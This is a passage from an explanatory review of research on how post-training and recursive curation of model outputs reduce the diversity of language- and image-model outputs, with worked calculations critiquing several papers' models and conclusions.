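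A model might fail because it refuses the instruction or because it can no longer tell which action fits the requested view. Dierking and colleagues described a view and asked the models which action expressed it. The models also got this wrong on most questions where steering had failed. The researchers then briefly trained the Llama models on these recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Similar wording in the two kinds of prompt may account for part of the recovery, but the result suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it.

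Multiple-choice questions also made the loss look more abrupt than it was. Some models that no longer picked the opposing action could still argue for it in free-form answers, although further training reduced this ability too.

### How alike are different models?

Jiang and colleagues found that consulting several models restores less variety than one might hope. They tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations, with 50 answers to each. The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models in Alibaba's Qwen family gave the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

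Answers to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even when their ideas differ, so some of these pairs will pass 0.8. Using answers from 43 of the original study's models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed that mark. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of all pairs did, in a run with a sampling method meant to increase variety. By this comparison, high similarity is two to three times as common as different ideas alone would produce, so the effect is real but smaller than it appears from the 61.2% alone.

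Another of the original measurements is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that about eight different models had written the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, and one if the models were completely distinct. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The best-known example, the metaphor of time as a river, needs a human baseline because people have used it since antiquity, so models that favour it may be reproducing a human habit.

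#### The measure changes the answer

Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity. The embedding score correlated at 0.42 with their judgments of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches the answers sentence by sentence. The embedding score correlated at 0.14 with their judgments of form, such as layout and length.

They then compared 18 recent models on 279 requests, using 25 measures. To put these on one scale, they calculated

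N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

where the random distance comes from pairs of answers drawn from all requests and models. A score of 1 means that two models' answers are as alike as two answers from one model. A score of 0 means that they are as different as random pairs. For embeddings, N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or 0.91. For overlap in short word sequences it is 0.34, and for the way answers end it is 0.10. The models made similar points in different words and kept their own habits of presentation.

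The 0.91 depends partly on the choice of scale. Answers from two different models are 74% further apart than answers from one model (0.176 against 0.101), but both distances are small compared with 0.895, which comes mostly from answers to unrelated requests. Qiu and colleagues use N to rank the measures and the raw distances to study change over time.

The researchers compared those distances across five open model families, taking one model a year from each between 2024 and 2026. Distances within a model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them, so newer models repeated themselves more. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them. Even measures of meaning moved in opposite directions. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, while the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. A study that used only embeddings would have reported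 that the models were converging. The models' sizes and designs also varied from year to year, so the trends can't be attributed to a particular cause.

### How do models compare with people and the web?

Models can also be more varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares the two using a collision ratio, which is the chance that two answers from a model match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than people. If people split evenly between two options, two people's answers match half the time. If a model splits 90/10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so its ratio is 1.64.

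The researchers compared four small models with answers to three large public opinion surveys. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where a ratio above 1 means the model's answers were too uniform. For computer programs, the researchers measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Some models wrote more varied programs than the people whose accepted solutions served as the reference. Both errors matter when a model is used to simulate a population, because too little variety hides disagreement and too much exaggerates it. Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions, which is evidence against the idea that language models are inherently narrow.

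*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 models with the web. The researchers gave the models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, broke the answers into about 70 million factual claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of different claims per topic. In every model family except Qwen, this number generally rose from the earliest models (late 2022) to the latest (2025).

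No model produced as much variety as a simple web search. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged an effective 2,621 claims per topic, while up to 40 top Google results for the topic's name averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the method understates the variety of the search results. (The University of Copenhagen's news article on the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied, but the study's averages make it about 16% less.) The comparison covers what many readers would collectively see across dozens of pages, so it doesn't reflect the variety available to someone who opens only the first search result.

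Wright and colleagues found growing variety, while Qiu and colleagues found growing repetition within models. Both results can be true because Qiu and colleagues repeated the same request, whereas Wright and colleagues varied the wording and asked for texts ranging from essays to explanations. A newer model may answer one question almost the same way each time but still include different facts when the question changes.

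### When is sameness a loss?

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types by which differences between responses a user would find meaningful.

| Type of request | Example | Differences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
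| Random choice | Roll an imaginary six-sided die | Another outcome |
| Problem with a checkable answer | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another approach |
| Factual overview | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Another theme, tone or structure |
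| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

A model should always answer that 196 has nine divisors, but a student might benefit from seeing two ways to find that number. A measure that ignores the type of request can mistake harmless rewording for diversity. In a small study, Jain and colleagues had people judge whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers differed in a meaningful way. Embedding distance correlated with those judgments at 0.79 for creative writing but only 0.43 for questions with one correct answer. Language models given the definitions in the table did better overall, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The figures for individual types are rough because each type had only 15 pairs.

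Even where answers have a clear standard, a fall in diversity can combine a useful loss of errors with a harmful loss of variety among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects by comparing the fall among all answers with the fall among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, less than 10% of the fall remained among correct answers, so nearly all of the lost variety came from removing errors. The share that remained was 57–64% on mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

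The narrowing among correct answers matters in practice because users and developers often sample several answers and keep the most common one, which helps only if the answers are partly independent. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 percentage points from a vote over 16 attempts, and the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

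### How much of the loss comes from pooling preferences?

These studies give good evidence that post-training changes diversity, but much weaker evidence that pooling people's preferences causes the change. A direct test would train copies of one base model on the same comparisons and vary only how the annotators' disagreements enter the training, which none of these studies does. Kirk and colleagues' work on summaries comes fairly close because it compares models before and after RLHF, but RLHF can make outputs less varied by reducing errors as well as by overriding minority preferences.

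Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs came from Delta Learning, which treats a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's, and GPT models judged others. None came from pooled human votes, so the 23-point fall in Instruct measures what DPO did with those pairs. It doesn't measure how a 60/40 split among people would have affected the model. Dierking and colleagues control their training more tightly, but in their standard runs every preference favoured the same side, so the data had no minority to lose. They present the experiment as a study of one-sided training, not as a description of commercial models.

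Jiang and colleagues don't settle why different models produce similar outputs, but they list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination as possible causes. Wright and colleagues offer some support for pretraining data and memorisation. They found that larger models produced fewer different claims than smaller ones, perhaps because larger models memorise more. For five of the eight countries checked, the models' claims also reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one. Pooled ratings probably don't explain that pattern, and a shortage of local-language text in pretraining is a more natural explanation.

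Jiang and colleagues also tested reward models against 25 human ratings for each answer. The models' scores correlated less with the average human rating when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. This fits the idea that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally well. But a correlation tends to fall when the range of quality narrows, even if the scores are just as accurate, so the result for answers of similar quality is weak support.

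Pooled preferences may also reach a model indirectly. The models that generated Olmo 3's training examples had themselves been post-trained, as had the GPT models that judged some of its preference pairs. If human ratings had already narrowed those models' outputs, Olmo 3 could pick up the same narrowness by imitating them, and the loss would appear in the table of stages under supervised fine-tuning.

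## What happens when the outputs people pick train the next model?

A developer can push models towards popular outputs without RLHF by training each new model on the outputs people picked as favourites from the previous one. The picks then take the place of a reward model. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if this loop runs long enough, it eliminates every output except those with the highest reward, even when the differences in reward are tiny.

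### One round of the loop

Each round has three steps:

1. The current model generates K outputs.
2. A person keeps one of them. As in the Bradley-Terry model, each output's chance is proportional to e^r.
3. The developer trains the next model on the outputs that people kept.

If the new model reproduces the kept outputs' distribution exactly, then

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × H(x)

Here H(x) is K times the chance that x wins against K − 1 rivals drawn from the same model, so an output becomes more common if it wins more than 1/K of its contests. H is at most K, so with Midjourney's grid of four pictures, no picture can become more than four times as common in one round.

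In a very large pool, the rivals' total weight is almost the same every time, and the formula becomes simpler:

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the old model's outputs)

Each round of curation multiplies an output's probability by e^(r(x)) and rescales the results to add up to one. After t rounds, the starting probability has been multiplied by e^(t × r(x)), before rescaling. The RLHF optimum multiplies it by e^(r(x)/β), so t rounds of curation give the same result as one RLHF run with β = 1/t. The usual range of β for RLHF, from 0.1 down to 0.01, corresponds to ten to a hundred rounds. Ten rounds turn the earlier 80/20 split into odds of about a million to one.

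An RLHF developer sets the balance by choosing β. The loop has no such setting, and each extra round has the same effect as lowering β further. Training the new model also uses neither reward scores nor rejected outputs, so a developer who collects popular pictures from the web may be optimising for preferences without intending to.

### How a small edge grows

Suppose two outputs start out equally common, and e^r is 1.1 for the first and 1 for the second. In a direct comparison, the first wins only 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, of the time. With very large pools, the odds of the first over the second grow by 10% each round. After 50 rounds they are 1.1^50, or about 117 to 1, and the second output appears less than 1% of the time.

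Smaller pools slow this down. With two candidates and an even split, half of all pools contain the same output twice, so the person's choice in those pools changes nothing. The table shows the favourite's odds for different pool sizes, calculated from the formulas above.

| Rounds | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 50 | 11 to 1 | 37 to 1 | 117 to 1 |
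| 100 | 127 to 1 | about 1,360 to 1 | about 13,800 to 1 |

Pool size affects how fast the favourite takes over, but the favourite takes over in every column.

### Where the loop ends

Ferbach and colleagues' proof follows the average of e^r. In each round, this average rises by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r)

In the example, the variance starts at 0.0025. With very large pools, the formula guarantees a rise of at least 0.0023 in the first round, and the actual rise is 0.0024. By round 50 the variance is about 30 times smaller, so little further rise is possible.

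The average of e^r can never exceed its highest value, so the rises must eventually shrink to zero. Since each rise is at least proportional to the variance, the variance must shrink to zero too. In the long run, every output the model still produces has the same reward, which is the highest one available at the start.

The loop preserves the relative proportions of outputs with equal rewards, because H depends only on an output's reward. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions. Suppose three drawings tie for the highest reward, and the first model produces them 6%, 3% and 1% of the time. Their shares approach 60%, 30% and 10%, and the share of everything else approaches zero. If thousands of outputs tie, the final model's outputs can still be varied. But an output that the first model could never produce will not appear later, however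 much people would have liked it.

### Two tests on images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500 of them to train the next version. The chooser's rewards came from an image classifier that was 92% accurate.

In the first test, the reward was five times the classifier's estimate of the probability that the image showed an aeroplane. Over ten rounds, the model collapsed to producing aeroplanes. This confirms the direction the theory predicts but is weak evidence of how fast the change normally happens, because the preference was extreme. An image that certainly showed an aeroplane had e^5, or about 148, times the weight of one that certainly did not.

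The second test is closer to how people might filter images for quality. The reward was 15 times the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. This rule doesn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more unequal. Three independent runs gave similar results. Precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, went up, so a developer who checked only the quality of single images would have seen an improvement.

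### What real data changes

The researchers then repeated the second test using two-thirds real images and one-third curated ones for training. The ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

If α is the share of reference data in each round, the update becomes

p_new(x) = α × p_ref(x) + (1 − α) × p_old(x) × H(x)

The first term sets a minimum share for each output in the reference data. If α is 10%, an output that makes up half of that data can't fall below 5%, however unpopular it is.

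Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, worked out where the loop settles when pools are very large:

p(x) = α × p_ref(x) / (1 − (1 − α) × e^r(x)/c)

Here c is the average of e^r once the loop has settled. The table applies this formula to two outputs that are equally common in the reference data. It shows the favourite's final share when people choose it 52.4% of the time, as in the earlier example, and when they choose it 80% of the time.

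| Reference data in each round | Favourite wins 52.4% of comparisons | Favourite wins 80% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 68.3% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 70.2% |

A modest amount of reference data strongly protects an output that is only slightly less popular, but it does much less for a clear minority taste, which ends up close to its minimum. Falahati and colleagues likewise describe mixing in real data as only a partial remedy for lost diversity. Mixing also preserves any imbalance already in the reference data.

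The guarantees are stricter for small pools. Zhao and colleagues proved that the loop settles at a single result, whatever the starting model, if the share of reference data is above (K − 1)/K, where K is the pool size. That means more than 50% for pools of two and more than 75% for pools of four. Smaller shares may also be enough, but the researchers leave open what happens below these thresholds.

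Reference data also makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the rewards. If two outputs' rewards differ by 0.001, then without reference data, raising the lower reward by 0.002 switches the final model from producing only one output to producing only the other. With pools of four and 80% reference data, changing every reward by up to 0.01 moves the share of any group of outputs by at most one percentage point, no matter how many rounds follow.

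#### Keeping the old data

A developer can add to its training data each round instead of replacing it. According to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), earlier studies without curation found that this avoids collapse, although models slowly degrade if each is trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data.

Those studies concern a different problem, in which nobody selects outputs and models degrade because errors build up from one generation to the next. Curation narrows the output even when every model fits its data perfectly, so accumulating data can only delay this narrowing. In the example with a 10% edge and very large pools, if each round added a curated batch as large as the original dataset, the favourite's share after 50 rounds would be about 58% instead of 99%. It would keep rising slowly because the original data would make up a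 shrinking part of the total.

### Does disagreement between people stop the collapse?

Ferbach and colleagues assume each output has one reward. Zhao and colleagues add a random term to represent differences between people and changes in mood. In their version, the quantity that matters is the average of e^(reward + random term).

If the random term has the same distribution for every output, the loop still ends with the same top-reward outputs. With very large pools, the random term doesn't slow the loop, because it multiplies every output's average by the same amount.

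The result can change if some outputs divide opinion more than others. Suppose picture A always has a reward of 1, while picture B has a reward of 2.5 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. A wins 57% of direct comparisons. But the average of e^reward is 2.72 for A and 4.35 for B, so B takes over when pools are very large. In a large pool, at least a few copies of B are likely to get the 2.5 reward, and those copies tend to win. Pool size can therefore affect both which output wins and how quickly it wins.

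This extension covers only some kinds of disagreement. It draws the random term separately for each candidate, as if a different person reacted to each picture, but a real user who loves watercolours will favour every watercolour in the grid. Pluralistic curation, in which each selection follows a single preference, therefore better describes two groups with lasting tastes. The proof that noisy choices lead to collapse does not show that a divided public must cause it.

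### When models train on each other's outputs

Models often train on other models' outputs. Microsoft's Orca, for example, trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied networks of models that train on real data and on each other's uncurated outputs. They found that sharing outputs makes the models more alike, by an amount that depends on which models train on which.

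A more varied group of models may still lose less knowledge overall. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) retrained groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 language models on their collective outputs to test whether dissimilar models could correct one another's errors, and reports that diversity among the models reduced the collapse. The two results are compatible, since models can grow more alike while the group loses knowledge more slowly than a single model would.

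#### How more curation can backfire

With a single model, more curation raises the average reward. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) showed that if two models learn from each other, a developer who adds more human-curated data to each round may not raise their model's long-run reward.

Extra curation can lower the reward in two ways. Some of the curated data may come from the other model, whose users want something different, so training on it moves the model away from what its own users like. Or the curated data may at first move the model toward what its users like, but the other model's response reverses the effect.

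Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a model that writes captions and a model that makes images, each learning from the other. Captions have two features, and users care only about the first. Curated captions push the first feature up by one unit and the second down by one. Once both models have adjusted to each other, the upward push raises the first feature by 1, but the downward push on the second feature lowers the first by 1.5. The first feature therefore falls by 0.5, making the captions worse by the users' own standard.

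This example shows that a reversal is mathematically possible, but repeated retraining would never reach the equilibrium it describes. With the example's numbers, one kind of deviation from that equilibrium becomes about 1.64 times as large each time it passes through both models. In a larger simulation that settles, extra curation of one model still raised its own reward but lowered the other model's when the two were strongly linked.

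Zhang and colleagues also give a condition under which extra curation is sure to help. The direction in which curated data moves the model must be close enough to the direction that would raise its reward fastest. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine must exceed a threshold, which is higher when the link between the models distorts updates more. In the caption example, the cosine is 0.71, below the threshold of at least 0.997. The proof also requires enough real data in every round for the system to settle. In addition, it requires smooth, bowl-shaped training losses, which large neural networks generally don't have.

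#### Warm and cool pictures

The researchers also tested two image models on CIFAR-10. Simulated users preferred warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. Each round used 8,000 images per model, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's training data, which raised the curated share from 50% to 60%.

The extra curation raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of that model's generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting with a larger share. When each model took most of its generated data from the other (70% for one and 80% for the other), both ended with low rewards, and extra curation made little difference. The cool model did worst when all of its curated images came from the warm model, and its pictures gradually turned warm.

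In this comparison, adding curated images also reduced the share of real images from 50% to 40%, and both changes could have affected the reward. The preferences were also artificial, and some models ended up producing blurry, almost single-coloured pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiments as stress tests that show a reversal can occur. The experiments don't show how common reversals are.

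A test with two small language models suggests that developers could miss this kind of interference. One model summarised long articles, the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. After this training, the models scored about the same on their own tasks, which their usual tests measure, but higher on the other model's type of text.

### How closely do real systems match the theory?

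The collapse theorem assumes that each new model fits the selected data exactly, but real training uses limited samples. In a sample of 2,500 images, like the one in the CIFAR-10 tests, an output with a probability of 0.1% has an 8% chance of being absent, even if people like it as much as any other. At a probability of 0.01%, the chance is 78%. Rare outputs can therefore disappear sooner than the theorem predicts, and chance can favour one output over others that are equally good. Imperfect fitting can also have the opposite effect, because neural networks generalise and may produce outputs missing from their training data.

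The theorem also assumes that preferences stay fixed, which is doubtful if users tire of a style they see too often. It applies to each prompt separately, so a model could collapse to one watercolour for "a castle" and one ink drawing for "a ship", while the collection as a whole would still contain two styles.

The most important practical question is how much training data consists of model outputs that people selected. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than five million web pages and, after correcting for errors by AI detectors, estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 11.6% on the most central sites, measured by links from other well-linked sites, and 27.5% on the least central. A developer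 who favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less AI text.

For a rough calculation from these figures, suppose 24% of each round's training data was curated model output and the other 76% was human-made, split evenly between two outputs. With very large pools, the favourite's share would settle at 50.8% if it won 52.4% of comparisons, and at 58.4% if it won 80%. At present levels, web text alone would amplify a majority only moderately. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because a page counts as AI text even if a person wrote most of it and a model only edited it.

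Later stages of training can contain much more model output. For example, Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained to imitate solutions written by other models. But ordinary users had not picked those solutions as their favourites, so the theorem does not describe them directly. Image datasets are closer examples. Besides JourneyDB, Ferbach and colleagues point to LAION-Aesthetics, which includes generated images selected by a reward model trained on human ratings.

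The number of rounds also matters. With pools of four, a 10% edge produces odds of only 2 to 1 after ten rounds. Ten rounds could take years if each one means training a new model on the latest web data, during which developers may change their data and methods several times. A developer could complete ten rounds much sooner, and with far less human-made data, if each is a cycle of generating, selecting and fine-tuning within a single project.

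## What survives when a developer and its users both select outputs?

Developers often filter a model's outputs before training the next model on them, and users then decide which of the new model's outputs to share or upvote. Falahati and colleagues call this process the Alignment Game. They conclude that if the developer and the users have no favourites in common, the developer determines what survives and the users can only choose among what is left. Their equations don't support this conclusion in general. Users have no influence on the model if their picks never reach the training data. If their picks do reach it, selecting first gives the developer an initial advantage but not control over what survives.

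### How the game works

The game has two players: the Owner, who develops the model, and the Public, which stands for all of its users together. Each player has its own reward for every possible output. A round has four steps:

1. The Owner draws a pool of outputs from the dataset and selects from it.
2. The Owner trains the next model on the selected outputs.
3. The Public selects from a pool of the new model's outputs, for example by upvoting or sharing them.
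4. The Public's picks join the dataset, and the next round begins.

Both players choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, so each selection multiplies an output's probability by the weight H from the previous section. H is calculated from the rewards of the player making the selection. Falahati and colleagues keep the previous section's assumptions of exact training and fixed preferences. They also assume that the original data shrinks to a negligible share of the dataset, so it can't preserve unpopular outputs in the long run.

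The results depend on each player's favourites, the outputs with that player's highest reward. A player has more than one favourite only if several outputs tie exactly for the highest reward.

### Three predictions

Falahati and colleagues prove a separate theorem for each way in which the players' favourites can relate.

| Favourites of the Owner and the Public | Outputs predicted to survive |
|---|---|
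| The same | All the shared favourites |
| Partly the same | Only the shared favourites |
| Nothing in common | Those of the Owner's favourites that the Public likes best |

In each case, the survivors keep their starting proportions relative to one another, and the probability of everything else shrinks exponentially.

Suppose the generator of children's illustrations can produce watercolours, ink drawings and ink wash, a style that combines line and colour. The Owner likes watercolours and ink wash equally and prefers both to ink drawings. The Public likes ink wash and ink drawings equally and prefers both to watercolours. Ink wash is the only favourite they share, so the model ends up producing only ink wash. Falahati and colleagues call this a "lowest common denominator" effect, because it removes whatever only one player values most.

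Now suppose the Public likes ink drawings best, then ink wash, then watercolour, so the players no longer share a favourite. The theorem predicts that ink drawings disappear because the Owner doesn't favour them, and that the Public's preference then decides between the Owner's two favourites. Ink wash wins again, although it is now the Public's second choice. Falahati and colleagues compare this to users choosing from options that a platform's algorithm has already filtered.

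They also warn of a "consensus trap", in which agreement between developers and users destroys diversity, and suggest that a healthy system may need some disagreement. Agreement does speed up the loss. If the developer and users have the same rewards and the pools are very large, one round in which both select has the same effect as two rounds with a single chooser.

But by their theorems, agreement leaves at least as many survivors as partial disagreement does. Watercolour and ink wash would both survive if the Public shared both of the Owner's favourites, but if it shares only one, only that one survives. The most extreme result, a single surviving output, requires that the players agree on a single favourite or that only one output passes both selections.

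### Whose picks train the next model?

The theorems for partly shared and separate favourites require the Public to influence the model, but the equations that define the game leave this influence out. The Owner's pool comes from a dataset that includes the Public's earlier picks. But Falahati and colleagues treat the pool as if it came directly from the current model, which they trained on the Owner's selection alone. That approximation is accurate only if the Public's selection changes very little.

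Taken literally, the equations give

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × H_O(x)

where H_O is the weight from the Owner's rewards. The Public's rewards do not appear. This is the loop with one chooser from the previous section, so Ferbach and colleagues' theorem applies, and all of the Owner's favourites survive in their starting proportions. In the first example, watercolours would survive alongside ink wash, although the theorem for partly shared favourites predicts that they disappear. The Public would still affect which pictures circulate after each release, but this effect would never build up from one model to the next.

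Suppose instead that the Public's picks replace the dataset after each round, so the Owner's next pool comes from them. Then both players' weights enter the calculation. With very large pools, the Owner's selection multiplies each probability by e^r_O(x) and the Public's selection multiplies it by e^r_P(x). After rescaling, a full round gives

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) × e^(r_O(x) + r_P(x))

Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so it doesn't matter whether the developer or its users select first. Together they have the same effect as a single chooser whose reward is the sum of theirs, and the outputs with the highest total reward survive.

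This version supports the predictions for identical and partly shared favourites, because no output can have a higher total than one that both players rate highest. It doesn't support the prediction for separate favourites, because the highest total could belong to the Owner's favourite, the Public's favourite or a compromise that is neither player's first choice.

The table gives possible rewards for the first example.

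| Style | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolour | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ink wash | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ink drawing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ink wash has the highest total reward and takes over, as the theorem for partly shared favourites predicts. If the Owner's reward for watercolour rises from 2 to 2.01, watercolour becomes the Owner's only favourite, and the players no longer have one in common. The theorem for separate favourites then predicts that the model will produce only watercolours. But ink wash would still take over, because its total reward is 4 and watercolour's is only 2.01. The Owner would choose watercolour over ink wash 50.25% of the time instead of 50%, and such a small change could reverse the outcome only if the Public's picks had no influence.

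The Owner can still dominate if its preferences are strong enough. If its reward for watercolour were 5, watercolour would have the highest total and would take over even though the Public likes it least. A developer can also ban every output that breaks a rule, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives every candidate some chance of being selected. If the developer applies the ban in every round, users can only choose among permitted outputs, much as the theorem predicts. The developer's power comes from how strongly it selects, not from selecting first.

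Developers also control whether users' picks enter the training data. Midjourney users' picks reached other developers' training data through JourneyDB, but a developer who trains only on data filtered in-house would be closer to the equations as written, in which the Public has no influence.

### What is selecting first worth?

With very large pools, the order of selection has no effect once both players' picks count, although *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (Falahati, 2026), a master's thesis that develops the same work, states that order plays a critical role. Small pools give the first player an advantage, and a case with two outputs shows how large it is.

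Suppose the Owner prefers watercolour and the Public prefers ink. Each player sees two pictures at a time and keeps one. When the two pictures differ in style, each player keeps the one in its preferred style 75% of the time.

Let s be the share of watercolours at the start of a round. A pair contains two watercolours with probability s² and one picture in each style with probability 2s(1 − s). After the Owner's selection, the share of watercolours is

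s' = s² + 0.75 × 2s(1 − s) = s + 0.5s(1 − s)

The Public keeps the watercolour from only 25% of mixed pairs, so the share after its selection is

s_new = s' − 0.5s'(1 − s')

If watercolours start at 50% of outputs, the Owner's selection raises their share to 62.5%, and the Public's selection then lowers it to 50.8%. The Public doesn't quite cancel the Owner's gain because it sees fewer mixed pairs. Half of all pairs are mixed when the share is 50%, compared with 46.9% when it is 62.5%.

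This small gain compounds over many rounds. But if watercolours start out rare enough, the Public gains more than the Owner in each round. The table gives the share of watercolours after full rounds from two starting points.

| Starting share | 1 round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.8% | 63.6% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| 40% | 39.5% | 31.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% |

A full round leaves the share of watercolours unchanged when s_new equals s. Apart from the cases in which only one style exists, this requires s² − 5s + 2 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is (5 − √17)/2, or about 43.8%. Watercolours take over if they start above this share, and ink takes over if they start below it, even though the Owner selects first in every round.

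If the Public selected first, the dividing line would be 56.2%. The order of selection therefore affects which style wins only when watercolours start with a share between 43.8% and 56.2%. Outside that range, the style with the larger starting share wins whoever goes first.

Going first gives the Owner a limited advantage because it adds one selection, however long the loop runs. After that selection, the players alternate as they would if the Public had gone first. If watercolours start at a 43.8% share, the Owner's first selection raises them to 56.2%, which is the dividing line when the Public goes first.

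#### A small difference in strength can outweigh the order

A slightly more consistent Public can overcome the Owner's advantage from selecting first. If the Public picks ink from 80% of mixed pairs instead of 75%, while the Owner still picks watercolour from 75%, the dividing line rises from 43.8% to 60.7%, and ink wins from an even start. If the Public picked ink from two-thirds of mixed pairs or fewer, watercolours would take over from any starting share above zero.

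Pool size changes how much order matters relative to strength. With pools of four and the same rewards as in the original 75% example, the dividing line is 40.2%, so the first player's advantage is slightly larger than with pools of two. The advantage becomes tiny in very large pools. With pools of 100, a full round moves an even split by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and this shift approaches zero as pools keep growing.

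In that limit, the side with the stronger preference wins, however small the difference. Suppose the Owner chooses watercolour from 75% of mixed pairs (odds of 3 to 1) and the Public chooses ink from 80% (odds of 4 to 1). Each round then multiplies the odds of watercolour over ink by 3/4, so ink takes over whatever the starting mix.

Two results help show how large a pool must be for this approximation to work. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, a later paper by Falahati and colleagues, proves that the error in the selection weights shrinks at least as fast as √(log K/K), up to a constant factor. In one of its simulations, pools of 256 or more gave nearly identical results. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) proves that the minimum ground a lower-reward output loses in each selection approaches the large-pool value as pools grow. A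 choice from a grid of four pictures is well short of that limit.

#### What users see between selections

The order of selection affects the model that users receive, even when it has no effect on which output survives. The Owner trains each model immediately after its own selection, so the released model leans towards the Owner's taste until the Public selects again.

With very large pools and equally strong preferences, a dataset split evenly between watercolour and ink is still even after every full round. Within each round, the Owner's selection triples the odds of watercolour before release, so the released model produces watercolours 75% of the time. The Public's selection then restores the even mix in the dataset. The model's outputs therefore show a lasting favouritism towards watercolour that doesn't appear in the shared pictures.

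#### Keeping old data slows the contest

These calculations assume the dataset is replaced after each round, but the game's fourth step adds the Public's picks to the existing data. As with a single chooser, adding the picks slows the changes. It doesn't move the dividing line, because the new picks still shift the mix in the same direction.

It also undermines the theorems' prediction of exponential decline. In the example with pools of two, if each round adds a batch of the same size, a rare losing style's share halves only when the total number of rounds grows about sixteenfold. A disappearing style could therefore remain available for a very long time.

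### Do the experiments show that the Owner has control?

Falahati and colleagues ran two experiments, one with points on a plane and one with sentence lengths. The Owner selects first in both, so neither experiment can separate the effect of selecting first from any other advantage the Owner has.

#### Points on a plane

In the first experiment, each output is a point, and each player wants points inside a circle of radius 1. A point inside the circle earns a reward of 1, and a point outside earns −2 times its distance from the edge.

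The researchers began with 1,000 points spread evenly over a ten-by-ten square. In each of 100 rounds, the Owner selected 100 points from the dataset, and the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to them. The model generated 200 new points, of which the Public selected 50 to add to the dataset. The researchers tested three arrangements of the circles:

- When the circles coincided, the points gathered inside them, and both players were satisfied with nearly all the points.
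- When the centres were 1.5 units apart, the points gathered in the overlap.
- When the centres were 3 units apart and the circles didn't touch, the points gathered in the part of the Owner's circle that the Public liked best.

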